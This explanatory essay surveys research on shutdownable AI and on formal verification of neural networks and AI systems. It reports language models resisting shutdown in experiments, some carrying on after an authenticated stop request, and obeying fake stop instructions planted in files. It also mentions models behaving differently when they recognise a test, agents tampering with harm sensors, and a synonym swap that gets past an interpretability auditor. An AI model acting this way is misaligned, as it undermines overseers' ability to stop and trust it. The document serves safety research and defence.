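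One response is to accept the second type of agent. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down, so that if it escapes human control it switches itself off instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an AI might manipulate people into pressing the button, but Goldstein does not consider this problem as serious.

Thornley's own response is to build an agent that has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) called this the Incomplete Preferences Proposal in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, and it was later renamed the POST-Agents Proposal.

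Lacking a preference between two options differs from being indifferent between them. Suppose an agent can make 5 widgets in an hour and then shut down, or make 8 in two hours. If it is indifferent, adding a ninth widget to the second run makes it prefer that run, which gives it a reason to keep people away from the button for another hour. If it has no preference, it still has none after the ninth widget is added. People often feel this way about two very different careers, and a small rise in one of the salaries doesn't make them prefer that career. The agent still prefers 9 widgets to 8 when both take two hours, so it works properly for as long as it runs.

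Thornley and colleagues train such agents with a reward called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent repeats a task many times and earns less for a run if it has often chosen the same length before. It earns the most by varying the length at random and getting as much done as it can in each run. Simple agents trained this way in gridworlds learned to do both.

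Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the training to language models and then gave the models a new kind of choice, in which they could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happens. Training lowered the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts for which paying was the most likely answer fell from more than half to at most 1%.

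The second result is further from a solution than it sounds, because the averages still matter if a model picks its answers at random according to their probabilities. The trained Qwen model would then give something up to influence its shutdown about three times in ten. A summary covering four language models, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports that the share of answers that influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in models fine-tuned on a conventional reward. It calls these results early evidence.

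Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse, and that this loss may not be justified if the arguments for expecting a catastrophe are weak. Cullen and colleagues found that their gridworld agents were 11% or 18% more useful than ordinary ones on new grids, depending on the training algorithm. But they measured usefulness separately for each length of run, so an agent that often chose a short run when its owner needed a long one could still get a high score.

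### A proof that the agent will wait

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) returned to theory and split the agent's utility function into five parts. In order of priority, the agent should wait for human approval, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. Each part has a weight, and the first is so large that no gain from the task could make up for acting without approval.

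Nayebi proved that this agent always waits in a single round of the off-switch game, whatever it believes about the human's judgement. This removes the weakness in the earlier game and an odd effect that Garber and colleagues had found in 2025, in which giving the human more information can make a robot less willing to wait. But the agent will also wait for the toddler. Nayebi proved that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average. To rule this out, he had to assume that the human switches the agent off whenever that is the better choice.

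The theorem for longer tasks limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, but only if each safety margin in one round exceeds anything the agent could gain in all later rounds. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight. If the agent values each round at a fraction γ of the one before, the possible later gain is more than 8γ/(1 − γ) times that weight. The condition can hold only if γ is less than one ninth, so the theorem excludes any agent that cares enough about the future to be useful on a long project.

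The limit also loosens quickly, because it multiplies the agent's errors by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. When γ is one tenth, the factor for ten rounds is more than a billion.

Nayebi suggested ways to estimate each of the five parts with current language models, such as fact-checking for truthfulness, but did not report a trained system. He described the remaining work as the ordinary machine learning task of estimating the parts accurately. But the proof requires the estimates to be close in every possible history, and engineers can test them only on a sample of histories.

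A proof in Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) helps explain why a sample is not enough. Suppose a trained agent enters a situation from which it can't return to anything it saw in training. Its training gave it no information about the value of the states ahead. If shutting down is best under one set of goals that fits the training, we can swap the values of shutdown and some other state to get new goals that fit the training equally well but make the agent avoid shutdown.

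### Do current models stop when people ask?

In the best-known experiment on existing language models, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Thorstad considers the experiment weak evidence about catastrophes, because the models had been told to finish a harmless task.

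In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of work. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks, then observed what each model did next. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, 0.8% of responses did not comply on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on the third. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on one. Developers can now compare models on at least the first of the five requirements for corrigibility, and see whether a change in training helps.

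The signature matters because a language model receives its instructions as text, which anyone might have written, whereas the 2015 model had a single button that only the programmers were supposed to press. When the researchers removed the signature check, Fable 5's rate on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Fable 5 obeyed one of 32, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, obeyed 26. If the researchers had measured only how often a model stops, they would have counted those 26 as successes.

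Some models confirmed that the signature was genuine and carried on anyway. They often explained that the task came first or that they had nearly finished it. One treated a budget warning that included an instruction to stop as a reason to hurry. These explanations resemble what the theorists predicted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for example, quote Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But the explanations may not be the real causes of the models' behaviour.

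A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was about 95% or higher for tests built from standard benchmarks, and 79% for those built from real developers' sessions. All the tests involved programming. The user supplied every goal, so the tests don't show how a model would respond if it had acquired a harmful goal of its own in training.

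They also don't cover the second requirement on the 2015 list. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop.

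## What can be proved about a neural network?

A model that passed every shutdown test could still fail to shut down at the next request, whereas a proof can cover inputs that nobody thought to test. Shielding does not verify the neural network itself, and proving properties of the network required new methods.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the total. The most common function in verification research is ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Training sets the weights, often millions of them. An engineer verifying a traffic-light controller can find the line of code that keeps one road red while the other is green, but no single weight in a network stands for a rule like that.

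A search through every possible input would never finish. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has 7,399 digits. But the network's complete formula is available, and apart from the ReLUs it contains only multiplication and addition. A verifier can therefore treat the network as a mathematical problem, which is to determine whether any input in a given range produces an output outside the permitted range.

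### Bounding a network with two units

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

Suppose the specification says that the output y must never exceed 2.2. The quickest check, interval bound propagation, computes the lowest and highest possible values at each step through the network. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so h1 is at most 2. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 is at most 1. Adding these limits shows that y is at most 3, which is true but too weak to prove the specification. h1 and h2 cannot reach their limits together, because h1 reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and h2 reaches 1 only when x2 is 0. Interval bound propagation misses this because it bounds h1 and h2 separately.

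Linear bound propagation keeps more of it by carrying formulas instead of single numbers. Over the range from −1 to 1, h2 never rises above the line (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Adding that to x1 + x2 gives 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5, which is at most 2.5. This bound is closer, but still not close enough.

Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 settles the matter:

- If x1 is at least x2, then h2 = x1 − x2. The two x2 terms cancel, so y = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
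- If x1 is less than x2, then h2 = 0, so y = x1 + x2, which is less than 2.

The true maximum is therefore 2, and the specification holds. The proof needs the exact formulas as well as the split, because adding separate limits after splitting the inputs would still give an upper bound of 3 when x1 is at least x2. If the specification had been "y never exceeds 1.9", the same search would have found a counterexample, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which anyone could check by running the network.

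The unit h1 needed no split, because x1 + x2 is never negative. But a unit whose total might be positive or negative has two cases, so each such unit can double the number of combinations. Ten of these units can produce 1,024 combinations, and 300 can produce a 91-digit number of them. Modern verifiers use "branch and bound" to avoid checking most of these. They compute bounds, split a unit only if the bounds are too weak, and stop work on a branch as soon as its bounds prove the specification.

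### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues described an early way to postpone the splits. Their program searches for a counterexample. It writes the network's sums as linear equations, which the long-established simplex algorithm can solve, and temporarily allows a ReLU's output to differ from the value its input requires. It then corrects these mismatches, splitting a unit only when the corrections do not resolve its mismatch.

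Suppose the program looks for an input to the small network that makes y at least 2.5. It might start with x1 = x2 = 1, h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.5. This gives y = 2.5 but breaks a ReLU, because h2 should be 0 when the inputs are equal. Setting h2 to 0 lowers y to 2. Lowering x2 to 0.5 instead makes h2 = 0.5 correct, but it lowers h1 to 1.5 and y to 2. The program can then split on the sign of x1 − x2, find no solution in either case, and conclude that no counterexample exists. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that in larger networks this approach often lets the program safely ignore many of the ReLUs, which cause most of the difficulty.

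Katz and colleagues tested their verification method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 networks with 300 units each, and the method could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories. A specification can therefore use aviation terms, for instance that the network must never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The proofs that finished took anywhere from seconds to days, and others never finished.

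### The 2026 competition

Developers of verifiers have compared their tools in an annual competition since 2020. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool can prove the property, produce a counterexample or reach no result. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a main track with 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, up from 16 benchmarks the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

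The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Its results on some of the benchmarks were:

| Network | Parameters (learned numbers) | Property | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | A simulated drone stays stable | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Paraphrases get the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
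| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Turn advisories obey set rules | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | Same | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same | 18 of 18 |

Three tools settled all the collision-avoidance cases, which once took days, within a limit of about two minutes each. They found that 47 of the 186 properties were false. On the traffic-sign cases, the winner found 36 counterexamples but proved no properties.

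A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is roughly 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, yet the winner proved every property of VGG16. Some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves few units that could switch between their two cases. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also contain operations that are harder to approximate with straight lines than a ReLU is. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more units that can switch. PyRAT, which came third overall, settled 78% of the Relusplitter cases.

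These percentages do not measure how often a verifier would succeed on a network built for ordinary use. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude cases that simple methods could prove, which lowers the scores. On the other hand, developers can tune their tools for each benchmark, and almost a third of all cases come from the small sentence classifiers.

Training a network to be easy to verify can make it much less useful. Kaulen contributed image classifiers that represent the state of the art in this kind of training. One of them labels 84% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% of the images keep their correct label when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. A similar network labels 57% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35% keep their correct label under changes of up to 8/255.

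### When a verifier is wrong

The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, but the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If a tool reports that a property holds, they accept the result unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool can therefore score points for a result it has not proved. SobolBox, for example, received full marks on two benchmarks. It samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values, and its designer acknowledges that when it reports that a property holds, the result is unsound.

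On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, far more than the winner's 123. But the benchmark's designers had removed the cases for which they could find counterexamples, so there was little chance of exposing a false claim. The organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks, and I would not count its 200 results as proofs without further evidence.

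Ladner and colleagues also list 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 from nnenum. The winner had one, on a benchmark its own team had designed to catch unsound verifiers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

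Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different network from the one that runs, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order in which they are added. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10,000,000,000,000,000 and then subtracting the large number gives 0, but subtracting the large number from itself before adding 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concluded that current verification methods are not sound in general for deployed networks, and that a guaranteed fix would probably take a prohibitive amount of computation.

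### How much of a language model can a verifier handle?

The two vision transformers in the table have only two or three layers and label about 60% of images correctly. The competition also included a group of image generators with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, including one with a vision transformer. The winner settled 20 of the group's 21 cases. But these generators have only five inputs, while a language model receives hundreds of numbers for every word.

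So far, researchers have mostly verified parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different words, in OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. In the model's second layer, with changes of up to 0.001 to the numbers that represent the text, the paper's method certified one property in 47.9% of cases, compared with 0.2% for CROWN, an established linear-bound method. Memory is another limit, because standard tools need to hold all of a network's weights and bounds on a single processor. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapted techniques used to train large models to split the weights and bounds across several processors.

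In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a verifier to test tools for reading a model's internal state. Researchers often train a simpler network to imitate part of a language model, because the simpler network's units, or "features", are easier to label. In one example, an auditor blocks a request after seeing a feature for cultivating a pathogen. When someone replaces a word in the request with a synonym, the strongest features are about workplace culture, and the auditor lets it through.

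Ladner and Althoff enclosed the internal effects of such substitutions in a continuous region and bounded how far the imitation could differ from the original within that region. For GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger differences there, so loose verifier bounds don't fully explain the growth. Training the imitation with the verifier in mind reduced the proven limit on the gap by about 90% in one layer. Even then, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 strongest features after a substitution. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym substitutions.

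The researchers verified one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". To join the results, they would have to show that every possible output of one layer falls inside the region they verified for the next. In one layer they examined, the verified region was about five times too small.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A verifier with no explanation of how a network works has to check every combination that its bounds cannot exclude. Gross and colleagues tried to reduce that work by supplying an explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they trained small transformers to find the largest number in a list.

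With lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64. If researchers find that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, they can check that the larger number in each of the 4,096 ordered pairs attracts more attention, and that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. They must also make a worst-case allowance for the attention that goes to the wrong numbers. Because the number of pairs does not depend on the length of the list, this kind of proof can remain short even when a full search becomes impossible.

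*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A verification program takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. If the explanation is poor, the guaranteed accuracy will be low or the proof will be long, so the result also measures how well people understand the network. This is a stricter test of understanding than asking whether an explanation sounds plausible.

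Gross and colleagues found that more understanding gave shorter proofs, but they also found the main obstacle to applying the method to larger networks. A real network contains many small effects that no explanation covers. Most of them probably cancel out, but a proof has to assume the worst case for all of them at once, and these allowances compound until the guarantee is worthless. The experiments used single-layer transformers that lacked several standard components. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have since worked on the same method. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which proposes a different approach, says that compact proofs give stronger guarantees but do not yet scale to its own larger experiments.

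The guarantee also covers average accuracy over a chosen set of inputs. A network proved to be right at least 95% of the time can still be wrong on the other 5%, and those could be the inputs that matter most.

### Giving up certainty

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case allowances with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies theoretical problems in AI safety, was already looking for a rigorous way to make such estimates. Its paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) proposes a "heuristic estimator", an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The estimator treats two quantities as independent unless an argument connects them. Mathematicians already reason this way informally. According to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic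 Estimators* (2024), Terence Tao used the presumption of independence to explain why the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, is probably true.

The network with two units shows how an argument can change an estimate. Suppose x1 and x2 are random numbers between 0 and 1, and an accident happens if h1 exceeds 1.5 and h2 exceeds 0.5. Each event has probability 1/8. Without an argument connecting them, the estimated chance of an accident is 1/8 × 1/8, or 1/64. Then someone points out that h1 exceeds 1.5 only if x1 + x2 does, and h2 exceeds 0.5 only if x1 − x2 does. Adding these two inequalities gives 2·x1 > 2, which is impossible, so the estimate falls to zero.

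The presumption can also make an accident seem less likely than it is. Suppose the accident requires both h2 and x1 to exceed 0.5. The estimate is 1/8 × 1/2, or 1/16, but the real probability is 1/8 because h2 can exceed 0.5 only when x1 does. Overlooking an argument can make a heuristic estimate too high or too low, whereas a compact proof would be weaker but still correct. In a large network, an estimate that overlooks a connection between two rare events could miss most of the danger.

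The approach could still be useful, because a network that fails on one input in a billion would pass almost any practical test. An estimate derived from its weights might reveal the problem without anyone finding the input. But in 2022 ARC had no algorithm that met all its requirements, and it listed finding one as an open problem. MIRI's diamond-maker had a similar problem, since people could say what the program should achieve but not how to write it. The 2024 paper studied a further requirement, modelled on the rule in probability theory that your current estimate should equal the average of the estimates you expect to make after learning more.

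### What the proved properties mean

Most of the image properties in the competition concern stability. A typical proof for the vision transformers shows that the label of a particular picture stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of its range. A person has to supply the correct label, and the proof applies only to pictures very close to the original. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language and checks whether synonyms can change a model's prediction.

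The sentence-classifier benchmark, safeNLP, sounds closer to what people want from a safe AI. Part of it concerns chatbots that should admit to being machines when someone asks whether they are. Its designers took sentences that ask this question, generated paraphrases, and used a separate language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box around the paraphrases of each sentence. The verifier has to show that a small network classifies every point in each box as the same question.

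The benchmark combines these cases with others about medical advice, and the winner proved 418 properties and refuted 662. A refutation doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier misreads a real sentence, because many points in a box may not correspond to one. A proof doesn't cover a new paraphrase that falls outside the box, a mistake by the language model that produced the numbers, or what the chatbot answers once the classifier has recognised the question.

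A chatbot could answer every paraphrase of a question with the same lie, so proving that its answers are stable would not prove that it is honest. To prove that a model does not deceive, someone would first have to define deception as a property of its inputs, outputs and internal numbers. The definition would probably have to include what is true, what the model represents as true and what the listener will come to believe. Labelled features might one day help with the model's representations, but Ladner and Althoff found that today's labels can change when a word is replaced with a synonym. The network does not contain the facts about the world or the listener, so a verifier would need another source for them.

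"Causes no harm" has the same difficulty, though the competition comes closer to it for simple machines. In one benchmark, the verifier receives a controller, equations for how the machine moves, and a learned test that marks some states as safe. It must determine whether every state marked safe obeys the machine's constraints and leads only to other states marked safe. The winner settled all 12 cases, and half of the learned tests turned out to be flawed. These problems have between two and six variables, and what counts as a violation is already specified. Sasaki (2026) describes a sister competition for controllers together with the systems they operate.

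In the drone benchmark, even the physics model is a neural network, trained to approximate how a drone moves in two dimensions. The winner's proofs apply to that approximation, so they don't rule out a crash if a real drone moves differently.

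## Can a whole AI system carry a mathematical guarantee?

A proof that a drone won't crash would have to cover the motors, the sensors and the wind as well as the neural network. Several researchers have proposed guarantees this broad for AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. In the 2010s, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggested an early version, in which people would build AI systems limited enough to prove safe, then use them as "scaffolding" for designing more powerful ones. In 2015, Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark published research priorities that separated verification from validity, the question of whether a system that meets its specification might still do something unwanted.

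Sanjit Seshia and colleagues listed the obstacles to what they called "verified AI". One is that nobody can write an exact specification for recognising a pedestrian. They suggested specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, since "the car never hits anyone" is easier to define than "the camera software recognises people". But this makes the proof harder, because it now has to account for brakes, roads and pedestrians.

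### Machines that demand a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that computers run only programs that come with a proof that they obey certain rules. The idea comes from "proof-carrying code", which George Necula introduced in a 1998 thesis. The supplier must find the proof, which is hard, but the user's computer only has to check it, which takes little computation. The user does not need to trust the supplier, even if it is a hostile superintelligence, because even a superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem.

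Tegmark and Omohundro extended the idea to hardware. A graphics processor would run only certified programs, and a DNA synthesiser would make nothing without a proof of safety. They considered a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. The design software, the laboratory's machines and the drones would each require a proof, so any of them could stop the attack.

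They expected AI to discover a useful algorithm and a person or another AI to rewrite it as ordinary code, which would then be certified. They thought neural networks were too messy to verify easily. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example in which his group's software examined a network that had learned to add and produced Python code for the same task. The group then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set.

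Unlike addition, "don't drive humanity extinct" has no exact specification. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested starting with easier targets, such as a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. In their subtitle, they call provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI", arguing that if no proof of safety exists, a malicious AGI will very likely find the weakness. That is a reason to want a proof, but it does not show that anyone can produce one.

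### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), to which Omohundro, Russell, Tegmark and Seshia contributed, is the fullest statement of the idea. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier establishes that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, and the AI can remain a black box.

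They graded each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| | Low | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges follow their intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
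| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

An engineer can mix levels within one system. Dalrymple and colleagues thought a system might have Level 5 guarantees for its sensors and much weaker models of society. But a strong component does not make up for a weak one. For example, a Level 10 proof about a Level 1 simulator applies only to the simulator, not necessarily to the world it models.

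"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above. A Level 8 verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much it has left unchecked. But the paper's definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows a risk estimate that would become correct only with unlimited computation, and such an estimate may be badly wrong when someone relies on it. An Open Philanthropy adviser had made much the same complaint about MIRI's theorems on what a reasoner will eventually learn.

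Human behaviour is especially hard to model, because a model of a person that was both accurate and readable would itself amount to an AGI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested listing everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. For example, the verifier would have to show that a car is safe whichever of the listed things a pedestrian does. This is cautious, but the longer the list, the fewer things the car can do. If the list includes jumping off the kerb at any moment, the car may have to crawl past every pedestrian.

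### A simple backup for a complicated driver

Engineers can avoid verifying the most complicated part of a system, the main controller, by adding a simpler runtime monitor and a simpler backup controller. The main controller, which may be a neural network, runs the system while the monitor watches it. The monitor switches control to the backup before the situation becomes too dangerous for the backup to handle.

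A self-driving car with a top speed of 20 metres per second and a backup controller that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from top speed. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the car covers up to 10 metres more, so the monitor must start handing control to the backup while at least 50 metres of clear road remain. From these numbers, an engineer can prove that the car will stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle, whatever the neural network outputs. The shield that kept a water tank below 100 litres worked on the same principle.

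On an icy road, the brakes might slow the car at only 2.5 metres per second squared. The car then needs 90 metres to stop, and it hits the obstacle even though the proof contains no mistake. The engineer could always assume ice and hand over to the backup at 90 metres, but on a dry road the backup would often brake unnecessarily.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommended that the backup have a smaller specification than the main system and rely on weaker assumptions. They also wanted the monitor to check for signs that the world model is wrong. It might compare how quickly the car slows at each junction with the model's prediction, and reduce the car's speed if the two differ. This works only if the ice is detectable before the emergency. The monitor also cannot respond to a bad model by switching everything off, since a car on a motorway is not safe without a driver.

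### One in a million, if the model is right

Suppose a verifier proves that harm has a probability of at most one in a million within the world model, and that the model has a 1% chance of being materially wrong. In the worst case, a wrong model always leads to harm. The total probability of harm is then at most

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01000099,

or very slightly more than 1%. A better proof hardly helps. Reducing the one in a million to one in a billion still leaves the total at about 1%, whereas halving the chance of a modelling error halves it.

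The real risk may be much lower, because many modelling errors are harmless. If only one wrong model in ten led to harm, the total risk would be about 0.1%. But neither the "one in ten" nor the 1% can come from the proof. Both describe how the model relates to the world, so people have to estimate them from tests and experience.

According to a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, if a model has at most an ε chance of failing at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, that minimum is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. This decline is one reason to approve an AI for a limited period and then verify it again, as they proposed.

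An AI that searches for the best plan can make modelling errors more dangerous. Suppose the model wrongly approves 1% of plans. A plan picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of them, but a search through thousands of plans may favour those whose harms the model has missed. Tests on ordinary plans would underestimate this risk. Dalrymple and colleagues described a similar problem with specifications, where a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once an AI optimises against that measure.

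Testing alone also has weaknesses. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a human intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That inference is generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would still have a 37% chance of the same clean record. It also assumes that other people will keep driving as they did during the test, but they may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars. A world model at least makes such assumptions explicit, so people can dispute them.

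### Listening to the plausible pessimist

The calculation above treated the world model as either right or wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead spreads belief over many possible models, which it calls theories. The paper describes a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the majority may outvote the member whose theory is right, so the safe course is to adopt the committee's most pessimistic forecast.

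Real theories are not equally credible, so the method ignores pessimists whom the evidence has made implausible. Suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Its probability, given the evidence | Risk of harm it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is about 2.6%. The cautious method ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory only if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is 0.1, theory C falls short of the 10% it needs, so it is excluded and the estimate is 2%, the highest remaining prediction. If α is 0.04, theory C is kept and the estimate rises to 40%.

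Bengio and colleagues proved that this estimate is reliable if α is small enough. The threshold depends on δ, the chance of error one is willing to accept. If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never drops off the list, and so the highest prediction on the list never falls below the true risk. The proof tracks 1 divided by the true theory's probability. When that theory is generating the evidence, this number does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. They compared the number to a share price on which an investor can't expect to make money.

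The test used a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The payouts depended on a hidden pattern, one of 1,024 equally likely at the start, and the machine exploded if a payout was too high. The agent preferred high payouts, so its goal conflicted with its safety. To limit the chance of error to 5%, α has to be below about one in 20,000. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail blocked little and the agent often caused explosions. At middling values, the guardrail did about as well as the simple average.

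The theorem gives no guarantee once α exceeds one in 1,024, although in the test the estimates were too low less often than the theorem allowed. Even a guardrail that used the true pattern would be unsafe if its limit were too loose. For example, if each pull of a lever has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 25 pulls have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

The method can also handle an agent that could tamper with the sensor that records harm. The theory "this sensor reports harm" and the theory "this sensor reports whatever the agent wants it to" fit the evidence equally well until the agent first tampers. With a small enough α, the list very probably contains both. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. DeepMind's tomato-watering gridworld had no such guardrail.

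All this assumes that the true theory is on the list. The programmers of the slot machine could list all 1,024 patterns, but nobody can list every theory of how a power grid or a human body might behave. The bounds account for uncertainty about which listed theory is true, but not for the chance that all of them are false. Bengio and colleagues hoped to find bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell themselves about what might go wrong.

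They also left open how to compute any of this for a realistic problem. They planned to train neural networks to estimate the probabilities, and asked how to ensure that the agent had not learned to find loopholes in the estimator. An engineer who adopted their plan today would rely on one unverified network to restrain the agent, which is itself an unverified network.

### Dickson's objection

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argued that better proofs would not help, because nobody can model the physical world well enough. The software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 illustrates this limit. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that bugs would not make the program fail, but they proved nothing about the landing or about what would happen if a transistor broke. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis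 software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so removing all of the software risk would only reduce the failure rate to about 40%.

DNA synthesis is harder still. Dickson argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state. Researchers at Google had spent years mapping about a millionth of one human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes. He thought it would be even harder to guarantee that a chatbot never misinforms anyone, because its designers cannot know who will read an answer or what that person will do with it.

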